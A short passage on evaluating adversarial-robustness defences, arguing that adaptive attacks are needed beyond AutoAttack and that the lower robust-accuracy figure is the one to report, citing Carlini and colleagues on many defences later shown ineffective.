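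An adaptive attack is necessary even if there are no warning signs, because the earlier tests can all miss the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed were ineffective. If accuracy is lower under the adaptive attack than under AutoAttack, the evaluation should report the lower figure as the defence's robust accuracy, with the AutoAttack score beside it for comparison.
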